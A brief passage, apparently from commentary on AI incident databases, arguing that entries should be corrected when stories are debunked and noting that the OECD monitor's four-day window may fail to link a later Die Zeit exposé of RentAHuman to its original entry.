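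Databases should correct the original entry when a story turns out to be false. Debunkings often take weeks, and Die Zeit's investigation of RentAHuman appeared more than a month after the site launched. Because of its four-day limit, the OECD's monitor would probably not link an exposé published a month later to the entry it disproves, and might even count the exposé as a new event.
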